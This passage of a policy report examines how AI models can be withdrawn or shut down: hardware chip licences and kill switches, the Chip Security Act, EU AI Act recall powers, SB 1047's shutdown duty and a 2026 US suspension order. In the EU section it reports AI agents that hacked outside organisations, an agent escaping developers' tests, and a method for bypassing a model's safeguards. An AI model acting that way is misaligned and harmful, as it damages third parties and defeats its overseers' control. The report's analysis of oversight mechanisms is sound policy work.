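A licence system covers only chips that contain it. Manufacturers could build it into new chips, but the owners of older ones would have to install an update that gives them nothing they want. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. Smugglers would presumably ignore these requirements, so the chips they already have would keep working.

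The system would also not affect models small enough to run on the translator's laptop, which has no licensed AI chip. It would work best against the training and large-scale use of the biggest models, such as Kimi K3.

Petrie's main concern is an attack that someone could repeat easily on thousands of chips. Tampering with each chip's hardware would be slow and might need expensive equipment. A firmware flaw would be worse, because attackers could exploit it on every chip that had not yet installed the fix. A leaked signing key would let anyone produce valid licences.

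A regulator could threaten to withhold licences from a cloud company to make it withdraw one model, but carrying out the threat would stop every customer's work on those chips. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a later proposal, are meant to allow finer control. A secured processor beside the AI chip checks the chip's work against rules that can change, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Such a system could in principle block one computation and allow the rest, but to block a particular model it would have to recognise that model even after fine-tuning.

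*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that switch themselves off, or work less well, if someone moves them to an unauthorised area. It accepts that such measures will not be perfectly secure and defends them as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips. This is a reasonable standard for export controls, because every disabled chip leaves a smuggler with less computing power. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to withdraw a model, since a few working chips may be enough to run it.

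### Nvidia's objection

In August 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement against all such switches. A Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to reassure customers, but its arguments still deserve an answer.

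Nvidia mainly argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Its processors are in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so a malicious shutdown could put lives at risk. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia also compares a kill switch to letting a car dealer keep a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It accepts features that let people remotely erase a lost phone, because they are optional and the owner controls them.

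The argument is convincing against a remotely operated switch. Barbara Simons and Eugene Spafford gave state lawmakers much the same warning about business software that can be disabled remotely. The argument is weaker against Petrie's design, because a licensed chip accepts no shutdown command. An attacker who broke into the regulator's systems could delay new licences but not stop a chip with a valid one. The design is also not secret, whereas much of Nvidia's statement concerns controls that work without the user's knowledge.

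The comparison with the parking brake does apply to Petrie's design, because the owner would have paid for the chip and would still need a regulator's permission to use it. A government could withhold licences for political reasons. Requiring several regulators to sign would not make this harder, since any one of them could refuse. Petrie also mentions requiring only a fraction of them to sign, which would protect better against both a leaked key and a single hostile government.

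### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on the subject, leaves out an off switch. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us's tracking page, *Chip Security Act*.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a proposed addition to the annual defence bill, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI data-centre chips. The mechanism would have to help verify whether someone has diverted the chips to a forbidden destination. It could be as simple as a periodic inspection, or a declaration by an American company that all its chips are accounted for.

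Another option is to send the chip a signal and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says this can locate a chip to within about 50 miles, needs only a software update and cannot stop the chip from working.

The group also says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which overstates the June 2026 text. Under that text, nothing in the bill directs the Commerce Department to require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so the bill cannot be read as an order to install one. This provision does not forbid chipmakers from building one, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged.

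In *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy interpreted the bill as requiring a study of further mechanisms, including a kill switch. The June 2026 text still requires yearly studies of possible improvements but does not list a kill switch among them.

Industry groups have questioned whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

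Nvidia has since weakened the industry's case further. On 30 November it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections need only be "periodic", so a dishonest owner might have time to hide the evidence. The bill also now gives the department twice as long to act as the 180 days in the first version. Rehman calculates that improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill passes.

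The Act had not become law by early December 2026, but its prospects were good. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other chip-export measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). An analyst quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) expected President Trump to sign almost anything in that bill because he wants the military spending.

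If the Act passes, the Commerce Department may keep a record of where exported AI chips are and who uses them. The record could help officials find the data centres abroad that can run the largest models, though it would not switch off any model.

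## The EU AI Act and California's SB 1047: laws that require withdrawal or shutdown

Adobe chose to disable Flash, but the European Union's AI Act lets officials require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, using whatever control the developer has over it. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers, before training a model, to build the means to shut it down.

### What the EU's Act asks of a provider

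Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, partly through resellers, and discovers that the software marks down older people. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a withdrawal would stop resellers from supplying more copies, while a recall would deal with copies employers already have, for example by disabling them. If Flash Player had been an AI system supplied to businesses, Adobe's date check would have counted as a recall.

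Under Article 20, a provider (the company that supplies the system under its own name) with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. High-risk systems include AI for hiring and credit scoring, and safety components in products such as medical devices. The provider must act without waiting for an order, but it doesn't have to shut the system down if a correction solves the problem.

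### Which parts apply in December 2026

Article 20 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even after the deadline, Article 20 will not apply to many systems already in use. If the hiring company lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design after the deadline without meeting the new rules. Only a significant change to the design ends this exemption, which gives the company a reason to leave an old design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

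| Provision | What it does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3 | Defines recall and withdrawal | Applies |
| Article 20 | Makes providers correct, withdraw, disable or recall high-risk systems that break the rules | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Articles 75 to 75d | Let the EU's AI Office act against certain AI systems, including by withdrawal or recall | Apply, but many of the rules to enforce do not |
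| Article 83 | Lets national authorities have a high-risk system recalled if its paperwork stays defective | Has little to act on until the high-risk rules start |
| Article 93 | Lets the European Commission request the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | Applies since 2 August 2026 |

Examples of such defects on the European Commission's *Article 83* page include a missing declaration of conformity and a failure to register the system. An authority could therefore have a system recalled without showing that it had hurt anyone, although the provider would first get time to fix the defect.

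The AI Office, part of the Commission, alone oversees most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT. If a developer ignores an order about such a system, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the developer's average daily turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €20 billion, that is up to about €2.7 million a day.

The July regulation also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not supply a system intended for this, or one that foreseeably does it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Providers must also correct misuse that people report. The preamble limits this duty to corrections that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, and gives "open-source releases" as an example.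 The drafters seem to have accepted that a developer who has published its weights can do less about misuse than one who runs the model on its own website.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Article 93 concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which people can adapt to many tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may "request" that a provider limit a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Despite the word "request", the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

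Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Commission's powers as designed to escalate in sequence. A case would probably go like this:

1. The AI Office discusses the problem informally with the provider. The European Commission calls these technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice".
2. It formally requests documents and information.
3. It tests the model, or has outside experts test it, and can demand access to do so.
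4. It opens a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission may make binding.
5. It requests a restriction, withdrawal or recall.

The Commission may be able to skip some of these steps. Article 93 makes the structured dialogue optional. It allows the Commission to request risk mitigation only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, but sets no such condition for a recall. The Commission only has to find a recall "necessary and appropriate". The test is therefore vaguest for a recall, which is the strongest measure, though a provider could argue in court that a recall was disproportionate.

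Another gap is that the Act defines the recall of an AI *system*, while Article 93 concerns the recall of a *model*. A system is what people use, such as a chatbot, and a model is one part of it. The Commission would presumably apply the same definition to both, but the Act doesn't state this.

Models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet the EU AI Act's requirements, so the Commission would probably have to wait until then to recall one for breaking them.

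### From information requests to talk of a recall

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have asked anyone to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but it has started on the earlier steps. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, three weeks after the new powers took effect. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received them.

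On 11 September a journalist asked the European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and advises programmers to write their applications so that they can switch models just by changing a setting.

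In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. One case was the break-in at Hugging Face, and in the other an Anthropic model got into the systems of three organisations. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

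Lawyers quoted in the coverage doubt that the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Even if it does apply, a recall would do little about an agent that escapes from the developer's own tests, because recalls are meant for copies that customers already have.

### The US order against Claude Fable 5

The clearest government order of 2026 against deployed models came from the United States, which used export controls rather than a recall law. On 12 June, the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two of its hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

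Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this was the only way to be sure of complying. The company presumably had no quick way to check each customer's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and suggests that developers consider whether they need nationality checks.

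The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It examined a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, already known software flaws, and argued that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but outsiders could not compare its account with the government's reasons because the government had not published them.

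The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Customers had lost the models for about two and a half weeks without notice, whereas Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice when it retires a model itself.

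The order worked because Anthropic controlled the servers. It would have been nearly useless against an open-weight model, since foreigners would already have had copies and American export rules generally do not cover public material.

### What SB 1047 meant by a "full shutdown"

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered only very large models, chiefly those whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. Developers would have had to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training such a model.

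In the final text, a full shutdown meant stopping three things:

- the training of the model
- the model itself, where the developer controlled it
- all derivatives that the developer controlled, including plain copies and most fine-tuned versions

The bill also required the developer to write down in advance when it would use this capability, and to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure such as power or water. The developer would normally decide whether to shut a model down. No official could do so directly, but the state's Attorney General could sue over a violation and ask a court for an injunction.

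Cloud companies would also have had to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer rented enough computing power to train a model of this size. This could have stopped some copies outside the developer's control, but only those run by very large customers.

### Copies outside the developer's control

SB 1047 did not at first make clear that the shutdown duty was limited to copies the developer controlled. The version introduced in February covered copies and derivatives on computers in a person's custody, control or possession, but did not plainly state whose computers it meant. Open-weight developers objected that they could not switch off a copy on a stranger's machine. Wiener amended the bill and explained in June that the duty did not extend to copies the developer no longer controlled.

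Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, still argued in *Fortune* in August that a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate open-source work, because programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody might delete. Her argument was wrong about the amended bill, under which a start-up would have kept its own copy of a published model.

Open-weight developers had a better argument about liability. The bill still required them to take reasonable care that their models, and derivatives made by other people, did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. A developer that cannot stop a derivative might decide it is safer to publish nothing. Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought it reasonable to ask the richest developers to test for such dangers and take precautions. They were right that somebody should check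 a model before an irreversible release. But the liability would have discouraged some harmless releases, because developers can't predict everything that other people will do with a model.

The amendment made the shutdown duty possible to meet, but it left out the copies that are hardest to stop. A developer that published its weights would not have had to switch off any more copies than one that kept them private, even though many more people could misuse the published model.

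### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object to the shutdown duty in his veto message.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model at release, but it does not require a shutdown capability. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

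The state can therefore learn that a model is dangerous, but SB 53 gives it no power to order the model's withdrawal. A developer can bind itself by promising in its framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions, and breaking that promise can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for the largest developers, and they can avoid the risk by not making the promise.

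### Three dangerous models

Suppose that SB 1047 had become law, and that tests in December 2026 show that three new general-purpose models can each help an amateur shut down a hospital's computers. The first runs on its developer's servers. The second is about the size of Gemini Nano and comes with its developer's browser. The third is a large open-weight model.

| Model and law | Who would receive the order | What compliance would consist of | What would keep running |
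|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, EU | The developer | Refusing requests from the EU | The service in other countries |
| Hosted, SB 1047 | The developer, from a court, unless it had already acted | Stopping training and every copy it controls | Any copy outside its control, such as a stolen one |
| On-device, EU | The developer | Ending downloads in the EU and disabling installed copies there | Copies that are offline or blocked from updating; copies in other countries |
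| On-device, SB 1047 | Nobody, because the model is too small | Nothing | Every copy |
| Open-weight, EU | The developer | Taking down its own download page and warning users | Copies that people have already downloaded or posted elsewhere |
| Open-weight, SB 1047 | The developer, as for the hosted model | Stopping training and its own copies | Everyone else's copies |

Both laws are easy to apply to a hosted model. Neither would require the developer to delete the weights, so the developer could restart the service after fixing the problem.

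The on-device model would be far below SB 1047's threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For 4 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, about 1/400 of the threshold. Newsom's objection to a size limit is somewhat persuasive here, although a model this small is less likely than a very large one to have such a dangerous ability.

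The EU could still act against the on-device model. The Commission's guidelines treat a language model trained with more than 10²³ operations as likely to be general-purpose, so this one would probably qualify. The Act's definition of a recall leaves out people who use AI privately, so the developer could argue that a recall covers only the copies on office computers. But the Commission could argue persuasively that it covers private copies too, because Article 93 refers to the model without mentioning deployers, and an update that disabled only the office copies would leave most of the danger in place.

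The developer of the open-weight model could comply fully with the EU's request without stopping any copy that somebody else holds. A recall does not have to succeed, so a takedown and a warning might be enough. Companies that had built services on the model would need separate orders, and a person who runs the model at home would receive none. The orders to companies might have to come from several countries, because national authorities, not the AI Office, usually supervise a system whose maker did not also develop the model.

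According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models recognises that developers can hardly monitor open weights after release, and encourages them to concentrate on safeguards, documentation and warnings beforehand.
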